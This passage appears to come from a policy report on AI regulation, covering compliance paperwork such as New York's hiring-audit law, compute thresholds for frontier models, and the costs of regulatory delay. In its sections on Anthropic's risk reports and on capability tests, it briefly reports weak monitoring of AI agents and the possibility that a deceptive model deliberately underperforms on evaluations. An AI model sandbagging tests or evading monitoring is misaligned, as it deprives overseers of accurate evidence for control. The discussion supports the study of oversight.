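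AI companies and investors also fund both sides in elections. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are major backers of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that wants light national rules. It said in January 2026 that it had raised $125 million in 2025. In February, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These are early figures, not midterm totals, but they suggest that industry money is more likely to weaken AI rules than to produce strict ones. Hashim and colleagues expect AI campaign spending in 2028 to be far higher than in the midterms.

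## Compliance that leaves the risk untouched

In the imaginary country with the 900-person authority, every hiring tool comes with a certified file several hundred pages long. Those files can be useless even if nobody has captured the authority. Officials may have asked for them in good faith and companies may have completed them honestly, while the software still treats applicants as it did before.

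Compliance theatre means meeting the form of a requirement without affecting the risk behind it. It differs from evasion, in which a company breaks the requirement and hides the fact. Suppose a law requires employers to publish a bias audit of their hiring software. An employer that invents the figures is evading the law, while one that publishes accurate figures showing severe bias and keeps using the software has complied fully. Better inspectors would catch the first employer but would have no grounds to charge the second.

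Honest but immature measurement can look like compliance theatre from outside. Nobody yet knows how to test reliably whether a frontier model would deceive its developer, so any report on the subject has to rest on weak tests. The best way to tell the two apart is to see what happens when someone shows that a test misses the danger. People who are trying to measure the risk will change the test. If it stays in use because everyone already passes it, it has become theatre, even if it began as serious science.

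### Power and Edelman on paperwork and its purpose

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described part of this process in *The Audit Society* (1997). From the 1980s, auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. An auditor with a few days in a hospital cannot watch the doctors treat patients, so the auditor checks the hospital's own system of control, such as whether it has a procedure for reviewing mistakes and whether the right person signed the forms. Organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit. In some, a small department produces the records and everyone else carries on as before. In others, staff throughout the organisation spend time documenting their work that they could have spent doing it.

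Power's book argues from cases and does not measure how often audits fail. Checking the system is also often sensible. A food inspector can't taste every meal, and a year of refrigerator records is a better guide to next month's food than one clean sample. But this works because people know how temperature affects bacteria. They know much less about how a developer's management procedures affect what its model does.

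The sociologist Lauren Edelman showed how the measures organisations adopt to comply with a law can come to define what the law requires. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without specifying how employers should comply. Employers created anti-discrimination policies, equal opportunity offices and complaints procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers promoted as good practice. Judges then began to accept these measures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked. When Edelman and colleagues examined about a thousand federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999, they found that judges deferred to such measures more often over time.

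AI law also leaves room for compliance that doesn't reduce risk. California's SB 53, for example, lets each large developer write its own safety framework. A judge who later has to decide whether a developer took reasonable care may compare its framework with those of its competitors and accept it because it has the same headings, whether or not it made the developer's models safer.

### New York City's Local Law 144

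The best-studied case of AI compliance paperwork is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must have each tool independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell candidates that the tool is being used. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

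Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, explain what the auditors compute. For a tool that selects applicants, they use the same ratio as the 80% rule, comparing each group with the most selected one, and call it the impact ratio. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the women's ratio is

0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84.

This passes the 80% rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

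The ratio can also mislead because many applicants do not state their sex or race. Suppose 50 more people applied in the example above without stating their sex, and the tool advanced five of them. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate would be 47 out of 150, or 31%, and the ratio would fall to 0.63. That is the worst case, but Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

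When a tool scores applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women did, a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and those are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.05 ÷ 0.15, or 0.33. The published figure of 0.92 would be correct, but readers would learn almost nothing from it about who gets hired.

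Few employers publish anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching, up to November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report estimated that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. (Much of that software may fall outside the law.)

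Employers that have posted no audit may still be complying with the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its own decisions. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer has posted no audit and an outsider cannot tell whether it has broken the law or is exempt.

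New York City did little to find violations of its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, which called enforcement "ineffective". City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff rang its hotline to ask about hiring tools, operators misdirected 75% of the calls.

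Much of this is weak enforcement, so Local Law 144 is only partial evidence of compliance theatre. More staff and training could fix the missing audits and misdirected calls, but not the missing pass mark or the median test. If the city inspected every employer, every tool within the law's scope would have a published ratio, but employers could still use the most biased ones.

New York may soon show how much enforcement can add. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and a commissioner with a reputation for aggressive enforcement. If published audits multiply over the next two years while the gaps in hiring stay the same, that will be much better evidence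 that compliance is theatre than anything the city has produced so far.

### Self-assessed conformity and the PIP implants

Paperwork could fail to reduce risk in the EU even with strong enforcement. Under the AI Act, the providers of most high-risk software for hiring, credit and schooling will certify their own products. A provider must check its quality management system against the Act's requirements, judge from its own technical documentation whether the product complies, and confirm that its design process and monitoring plans match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, the EU's general sign that a product meets its rules. Among sensitive uses like these, only some biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, need an outside certifier.

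Legislators had a defensible reason for this choice. Few certifiers had any experience with AI, and a certifier who does not know how to test a system charges for an approval that is no evidence of safety.

A provider can do all of this properly without changing much. The Act requires it to examine its data for bias and take appropriate measures against it, but sets no limit on how unequal the software's results may be. A provider could document a thorough search, a modest correction and a remaining risk that it judges acceptable, and an inspector who only read the file would find it complete. National authorities will be able to go further by demanding the training data and, under some conditions, the source code. Whether they use that power will matter more than how many files they check. The provider's duties do not apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet say whether authorities will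 use it.

An outside certifier can also miss the risk, as one did with breast implants in the EU. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was approved to use medical-grade silicone, but for years it filled most of its implants with a cheaper, unapproved industrial silicone. Around 300,000 women in 65 countries received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, examined the design file and repeatedly approved the company's quality system. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and before each visit PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone and falsified the records. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

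PIP itself was guilty of evasion, and a French court sent its founder to prison for fraud. The certification resembles theatre, because TÜV Rheinland made its visits and the certificates were in order, but it checked a description of the product rather than the product itself. A German patient sued, arguing that the company's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or read business records unless they had evidence that something was wrong. Courts have since disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was negligent, with a Paris appeal court finding in 2021 that it was.

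PIP is an extreme case, and most certified implants were what their makers claimed. It matters for AI because software is even easier to swap than silicone. A developer can show a certifier one version of a model and sell another, or change the model the week after the certifier's visit.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Frontier AI developers now write long safety documents. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes regular risk reports under its own safety policy. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developer did not intend, was low. The report argues this through eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

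METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tested that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

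The document's conclusion was therefore probably right, but its argument didn't establish it, and a developer can use the same argument again. If limited capabilities were keeping the risk low, a more capable model with the same safeguards could be dangerous and still be rated low risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as "relatively lightweight", since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, though it did neither.

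METR had much more access when it reviewed a different danger, the automation of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would have been unlikely to reach that view.

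Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reported in a Japanese newspaper that on 15 October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, and that Anthropic has no veto over what they publish about risk. It can still remove confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. That is a fair commercial reason and may be a good safety reason too, but it leaves outsiders unable to check much of the evidence behind METR's verdict.

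Anthropic's reports look more like immature measurement than theatre, judging by what followed criticism of them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February edition did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) then published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the same lines. But Anthropic chose to allow METR's review. Under SB 53, a developer could refuse all outside review and still meet its duty to publish by truthfully summarizing an equally weak assessment.

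### What paperwork is good for

Defenders of paperwork argue that a document can be useful long after filing because later enforcement can draw on it. The Comptroller's staff could find 17 potential problems in New York only because companies had published their audits, and Gerchick and colleagues could estimate the effect of missing data for the same reason. If a weak law produces good records, a stronger regulator can later start from those instead of asking companies what they remember.

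Documents also create liability. It is hard to prove that a company was careless about bias, but much easier to prove that it signed a false statement about its tests. Lawyers evidently take this seriously, and the law firm WilmerHale advises companies in New York to list their automated hiring tools now and decide which records to preserve before the city contacts them.

The third benefit is that people who have to write a risk report every few months get into the habit of asking colleagues awkward questions. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in a classifier (software that screens a model's use for signs of danger) for chemical and biological weapons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, picks out other embarrassing disclosures, including an instance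 of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. A company writing purely for show would probably have left these out.

Liability can also stop people from writing things down, which weakens this defence. An employer in New York that publishes a low impact ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not complying at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and point out that a discrimination case can cost far more. Some employers may therefore prefer not to know their ratios. In the audits they collected, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. That could mean that most tools are fair, or that employers with bad results did not publish them.

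The usefulness of records also depends on what they contain. An inspector can later redo every calculation from a file of raw test results, but not from even a long description of the company's commitment to fairness.

### Tying the paper to the risk

The easiest improvement to a law like New York's would be to end null compliance. The city could require employers to file a short signed statement for each hiring tool they consider exempt, giving the reason. A missing document would then be a violation, and an inspector could investigate a false reason. Gerchick and colleagues recommend creating a central public repository, using a standard format and preserving old audits, after finding that employers and auditors often replaced the previous audit with the new one. With these changes, a researcher could trace one tool from year to year in an afternoon.

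A bad result also needs a consequence. If the law sets a pass mark, companies will aim for that number, as many already do with the 80% ratio. It may be better to require an employer with a low ratio to fix the tool, stop using it, or show that it predicts performance well enough to justify the gap. This requires regulators who can judge the employer's response, so it suits a high-capacity regime.

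Someone also has to test the product. After the PIP affair, the EU required certifiers of medical devices to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples. The AI Act allows certifiers to run additional tests during their periodic audits but does not require them to, and most hiring software won't have a certifier. Testing every system would be expensive, but a regulator could buy a random sample of systems each year, in the versions customers use, and run its own job applications through them. Developers who did not know which products it would pick would have a reason to keep all of them in order.

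The tester must be free to publish bad news. An auditor has good reasons to be gentle if the company chooses it, pays it and can suppress its report. METR's new arrangement removes the company's power to block publication but still depends on an invitation. A law could replace that invitation with a right of access. If commercial secrets prevent publication, the full evidence could at least go to a regulator with staff who can understand it.

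Inside companies, it helps to make a named person answerable for the result. In a 2006 study, the sociologists Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared diversity programmes at 708 American workplaces. Training and feedback for managers did the least to raise the share of women and Black people in management. Making particular staff or committees responsible for progress did the most, though both kinds of programme produce plenty of paperwork.

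Finally, a government has to check whether the harm has fallen. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. To measure effects on hiring, such a study would also need to follow the applicants the tools rejected, since they never became employees.

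## Rules tied to outdated technical measures

A good safety test does not help with a model the law does not cover, such as the one below the imaginary authority's computing threshold. That threshold relies on a technical proxy, a measurable property that a rule uses in place of the danger.

### Why legislators use a proxy

Regulating models by their capabilities would be more direct, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives this as the reason for using training compute, the total number of calculations that go into training. Developers have to buy or rent the computers in advance, so they can estimate training compute before the model exists.

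Compute is informative because of scaling laws. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as training compute rises, and better prediction tends to bring greater ability. But ability is only a proxy for risk, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, so compute is an even less direct one. The harm a model can do also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

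In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) list further advantages. Compute is cheap to calculate, and a cloud provider can help verify it without revealing a developer's trade secrets. Compute also rises with the cost of training, so a threshold spares companies that cannot afford large training runs.

According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, legislators first designed the EU's AI Act around the uses of AI, whatever the technology, and added compute thresholds only after ChatGPT appeared. CERRE considers the thresholds a significant departure from technological neutrality.

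### Calculating training compute

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. For most language models, the number of operations in training is approximately

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training data. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, explain where the 6 comes from. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, which adds four.

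A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

A model with 70 billion parameters and the same data needs

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The first is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and the second is below it.

The formula is accurate enough for most purposes. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10²⁵ from the formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%. For models that use only part of their network for each token, N should include only the active parameters.

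An inspector can also estimate computation from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of top speed they achieved. Meta used 16,384 chips that can each do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If they ran at 40% of that speed, 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations would take about 67 days. Estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two, enough to put the 70-billion-parameter model above or below the EU's threshold.

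### The thresholds in force

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that can produce language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose above 10²³ operations. EU law presumes that a model above 10²⁵ poses systemic risk. California's threshold is 10²⁶, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025), and New York will use the same figure.

| Law | Threshold | What it triggers | Way round the number |
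|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²³ | Duties on documentation and copyright | A model on either side may be reclassified according to how general it is |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the line |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Frontier-model duties, heaviest above $500 million in revenue | None |
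| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Similar duties, with the same revenue test | None |

The EU's July amendments left the main threshold at 10²⁵ (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for a higher figure to ease the burden on local companies. Erben and colleagues recommended 10²⁶. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to exceed the threshold.

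New York revised its definitions in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the original test for a large developer as more than $100 million in total spending on compute, and the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) sets out a new test based on revenue. According to Mondaq, the original law also covered some smaller models derived from frontier models if their compute cost more than $5 million. The amended definition of a frontier model has only the 10²⁶ test, so New York dropped a provision meant to close one of the main ways around a compute threshold.

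### How compute and capability come apart

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched with 10²⁵ in a little over two years. The estimate is uncertain and mostly describes older, smaller models. Erben and colleagues note that measuring the rate for frontier models would take prohibitively expensive experiments.

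**Distillation** means training a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs, which gives it much of the stronger model's ability without repeating that model's training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that small reasoning models trained this way often outperform small models that learn to reason through trial and error.

Sources disagree about how much of the stronger model's compute should count. A recital of the AI Act, an explanatory passage before its articles, includes compute used to generate synthetic data in the total. Erben and colleagues would leave out general-purpose synthetic data, partly because an auditor can rarely tell which model produced it. Their rule is easier to apply but makes the total a poorer indicator of what the finished model can do.

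**Reinforcement learning after pre-training** rewards a model for good answers, often to mathematics or coding problems that a computer can mark. Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 to measure only pre-training compute, because later training usually added about 1%. They acknowledged that improvements after pre-training could help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. The advice changed within a year. The 2025 study that Heim worked on with Erben recommends counting all computation that directly updates the model's parameters.

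The compute needed for this stage is also falling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that on-policy self-distillation matches reinforcement learning on reasoning with 10 to 100 times less compute. It gives the model feedback on each token of its own attempts, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning may give one score for a whole answer. The reduction applies only to this stage, but it can be enough to change a model's legal status. Suppose pre-training takes 8 × 10²⁴ operations and reinforcement learning another 4 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the EU's threshold. If the new method does the second stage with a tenth of the compute, the total drops to 8.4 × 10²⁴, and an equally capable model is below the threshold.

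**Computation during use** adds ability after training. The operator can let a model reason for longer, or have it write many answers and pick the best. For hard reasoning tasks, this is roughly interchangeable with training compute, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that it sometimes costs as much as a small training run. Erben and colleagues consider it outside the scope of a threshold for developers, since customers decide how much to spend. That division of responsibility is reasonable, but the regulator can't tell from training compute alone what the model can do for a customer with a large budget.

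### Harmless models caught and dangerous models missed

A threshold can be both over-inclusive, catching many harmless models, and under-inclusive, missing dangerous ones. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. That December it released Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and said it approached the 405B model's performance in some applications. These are almost exactly the two models in the calculations above. The EU's threshold separates them, although they are similarly capable at some tasks and both are now far behind the frontier.

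An over-inclusive threshold wastes officials' time and generates paperwork about models that pose little risk. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Erben and colleagues' projections of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ operations, made for three dates up to August 2026, ranged from 25 to about 2,000. A unit of 36 could examine 25 models with some care, but not 2,000.

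A threshold that covers too few models can leave a dangerous one unexamined. Modified models add to this problem because, under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the compute used for fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with further training, at typically less than 1% of the original.

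Raising a threshold catches fewer harmless models but misses more dangerous ones, and lowering it does the opposite. The right direction depends on the threshold's purpose. To watch the most advanced models, regulators have to raise it in step with the largest training runs, which Erben and colleagues say grow four- to fivefold each year. To catch every model with a particular ability, they have to lower it as algorithms improve. Starting from 10²⁵, the first threshold would rise to between 1.6 × 10²⁶ and 2.5 × 10²⁶ after two years. The second, if halved every eight months, would fall to about 1.3 × 10²⁴, more than 100 times lower than the first.

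Erben and colleagues choose the first purpose. They would set the threshold to catch the 10 to 20 most advanced models and rely mainly on other rules to cover older abilities that have spread to smaller models. That suits a regulator that has few staff and wants early warning of new dangers. It would not help the imaginary authority, because the dangerous model in that case is already well below the existing threshold and would be even further below a higher one.

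Heim and Koessler argue that a threshold need not fall as fast as algorithms improve, because society may become better at coping with a given AI ability. This argument is more persuasive for hacking than for biological weapons, because software companies can repair the flaws that models find.

### Hooker's objections and compute as a first filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Erben and colleagues summarise five of her objections and answer each one.

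1. Smaller models increasingly outperform larger ones. They reply that the Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk.
2. Neither 10²⁵ nor 10²⁶ has a clear scientific basis. They agree that regulators should explain the figure, and would derive it from the number of leading models to be examined.
3. The laws do not specify how to count compute for unusual designs. They propose counting from the hardware, which works for any design.
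4. Training compute ignores data quality and better techniques. They would reflect these in later adjustments to the threshold.
5. A fixed number soon becomes obsolete. They propose continuous review by an expert body.

The answers to the first and last objections depend on powers that some laws don't grant and that officials may not use. California and New York cannot designate a smaller model, and the EU had not changed its threshold by July 2026. Hooker's criticism therefore seems stronger against the American laws than the European one.

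Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk, and they defend using it only as a first filter. Developers of a model above the threshold would have to notify the government, evaluate the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine any further safeguards. They think Hooker overlooks that existing laws mostly work this way, and they add that most AI rules should not depend on compute at all.

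This defence works better for harmless models than for dangerous ones. An evaluation can clear a harmless model that crosses the line, though this takes some time and money. But nobody has to evaluate a dangerous model that stays below the line, so the second stage cannot correct the first stage's mistake. Regulators should therefore set the first filter low, but a low line also covers startups and universities and takes up more of the regulator's time. *Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, describes an emerging view in recent research that compute is useful for initial screening but that governments also need rules for how people run models.

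### Alternatives to a compute threshold

**Capability tests** measure something closer to the danger than compute. A government could require extra safeguards for any model that gives expert-level help with a pathogen, however little compute went into it. But testers need a finished or partly trained model, and small changes in the wording of a question can change the result. Proving that a model lacks an ability is also hard, because the testers may have failed to bring it out. Heim and Koessler warn that developers could choose favourable tests or make a model do badly on purpose, and that a deceptive model might deliberately do badly without the developer's involvement. Independent testers with unpublished questions would make such manipulation harder, but they are expensive and scarce. Testing every small model is impractical, so a regulator would still need a cheaper way to choose which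 ones to test.

**Entity-based regulation** applies to a whole company, much as bank supervisors oversee both a bank and its products. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed covering developers that spend very large sums on AI research and development. An inspector could then ask about a company's small models, its security and the systems it uses only internally. This would solve the imaginary authority's problem if the dangerous model came from a large developer, but not if it came from a startup. It could also burden harmless projects at large companies. A company might move risky work to a nominally separate firm, so the law has to define which firms belong together. California does this for revenue by including affiliates' revenue in a developer's total.

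**Revenue tests** are easy to check against company accounts. They also show which companies can afford to comply, so California and New York first identify frontier developers by compute, then use revenue to decide which of them have the heaviest duties. But revenue tests miss a well-funded laboratory with no sales, as the early draft of the FRONTIER Act did. A company close to the limit could also delay sales or book them elsewhere.

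A threshold based on the cost of training would cover that laboratory. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million in 2024. But computing gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 each year, so a fixed sum buys more training over time. The law would also have to specify whether failed experiments and researchers' salaries count, and developers would have reason to classify costs so that they stayed below the limit.

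Another possible measure is reach, the number of people who use a model. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure it and notes that some risks, such as bias, become systemic when a model is widely used. But reach is known only after release, and a model for making pathogens can be dangerous with very few users.

**Delegated power** lets officials change the threshold without a new law. The European Commission has this power, and Article 51 requires it to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In California, one version of SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier models, would have let a state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. For SB 53, legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which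 developers the law covered and instead asked the Department of Technology for annual recommendations, according to a later analysis by the committee.

Letting officials set the threshold makes the rules less predictable. Training a frontier model takes months, and the threshold may change in that time. Erben and colleagues suggest publishing expected ranges for future thresholds to reduce this problem. They also warn that leading developers could reveal or withhold information about their training runs to influence the threshold. Smaller companies could lobby for a higher one.

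The EU's experience suggests that the power to update a threshold is not enough if using it is controversial. The EU can also designate individual models, which may be more useful against a dangerous small model because officials can act on it without bringing hundreds of others under the rules. They still have to find that model first, and a unit with 36 staff will depend heavily on outside scientists to alert it.

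In California, officials can only recommend a change. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the first recommendations by 1 January 2027. The department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. Even if it finds that 10²⁶ no longer identifies the right models, that number will stay in force until the legislature replaces it.

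## Bans and delays that block beneficial uses

The imaginary authority with 900 staff cannot inspect the dangerous model because the model falls below its threshold, but it has kept a diagnostic system out of hospitals for two years. If that system finds tumours that doctors miss, some patients have died because of the delay.

A regulator can err by allowing something harmful or by blocking something helpful. A stricter test causes fewer errors of the first kind and more of the second, unless it is also better at telling good products from bad ones. A precautionary freeze is a large error of the second kind, a ban or long delay on a use of AI whose expected benefits exceed its expected harms. The law behind the British government's "Slow Burn" scenario could be an example.

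When a driverless car kills a pedestrian, the victim can be identified, and journalists ask which official allowed the car on the road. Nobody blames officials for keeping driverless cars off the road when a tired driver kills someone, because nobody can tell which of these crashes a driverless car would have avoided. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to delay, even when delay causes more deaths than it prevents.

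People sometimes protest against delays, as AIDS patients did in 1988 when they demonstrated outside the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to demand faster access to experimental drugs. AI developers also know how much a delay costs them in sales, and they can afford to complain about it. Officials will therefore probably hear much more about the profitable uses they are blocking than about less profitable ones, such as a screening tool for a rare disease.

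### Peltzman's study of drug approval

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the second error in 1973. The FDA had reviewed new drugs for safety since 1938. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe malformations in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, Congress also required companies to prove that new drugs worked. Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs a year that contained a new chemical from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

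Peltzman used the size of the drug market to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law, and he blamed the law for the entire drop in new drugs. He also found little sign that it had kept many useless drugs off the market. He concluded that patients lost about as much as they would have from a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

The main objection is that approval also prevents harm and creates trust. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence of its safety. This is a good argument for drug approval in general, but a weaker one against Peltzman, because Kelsey was using the older safety law and he was criticising the 1962 addition. The point about trust applies to him more directly, because a doctor can't run a clinical trial before writing each prescription, and a credible agency can make people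 more willing to use a new drug. Similarly, if a hospital refuses to buy diagnostic software until someone independent has tested it, approval may increase the software's use.

Other causes may explain part of the fall, since new drugs also became rarer in some other countries. According to a 1977 essay on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, there was no obvious way to tell whether the FDA approved drugs too readily or rejected them too readily, and policymakers gave attempts to find out an "exceedingly chilly" reception.

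Regulators can also speed up approval without relaxing their tests. In 2020, they authorised COVID-19 vaccines within a year by reviewing evidence as it arrived, while the companies still ran trials on tens of thousands of volunteers. If the diagnostic system has spent most of its two years in a queue, the imaginary authority could approve it sooner with the same tests.

### Driverless cars

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model that Nidhi Kalra and David Groves built to estimate the cost of delay. They compared two policies for the United States:

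- Companies start selling driverless cars in 2020, when the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver. The cars improve to about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of all miles after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives.
- Regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers trust them more, so they reach 80% of miles in 30 years. By 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives.

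In this comparison, waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths, partly because people keep driving themselves for 20 more years and partly because the software improves with the miles it drives. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions. Early release saved more lives in most of them over the short term and in all of them over the long term.

They did not conclude that governments should allow the cars as soon as they beat the average driver. A public backlash after one crash could stop the whole industry, so Kalra thought the right answer was "probably somewhere in between". (Her husband was president of a company developing driverless vehicles, and RAND states that he had no influence on the work.)

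Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, faced a similar backlash. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following year.

Waymo, Google's sister company, has far better evidence on the safety of driverless cars than anyone had in 2017. Its driverless taxis had covered more than 270 million miles in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports that they had about 185 crashes causing injury, 82% fewer than the 1,026 human drivers would have had there, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death.

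The counts of serious crashes are small. Alvarez (2026) reports 45 fewer serious crashes over the first 220 million miles, a reduction of 94%, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 48. At the American average of about 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only three or four deaths over 270 million miles, too few to show how much the cars reduce deaths. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance.

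Waymo's record makes a ban on its taxis in those cities hard to defend, but it does not show that companies should release cars that are only 10% safer than human drivers. The company got close to RAND's "nearly perfect" standard well before 2040, with a limited fleet in a few places. Regulators may not have to choose between allowing mediocre cars to be sold to everyone and waiting two decades.

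### What a five-year delay costs

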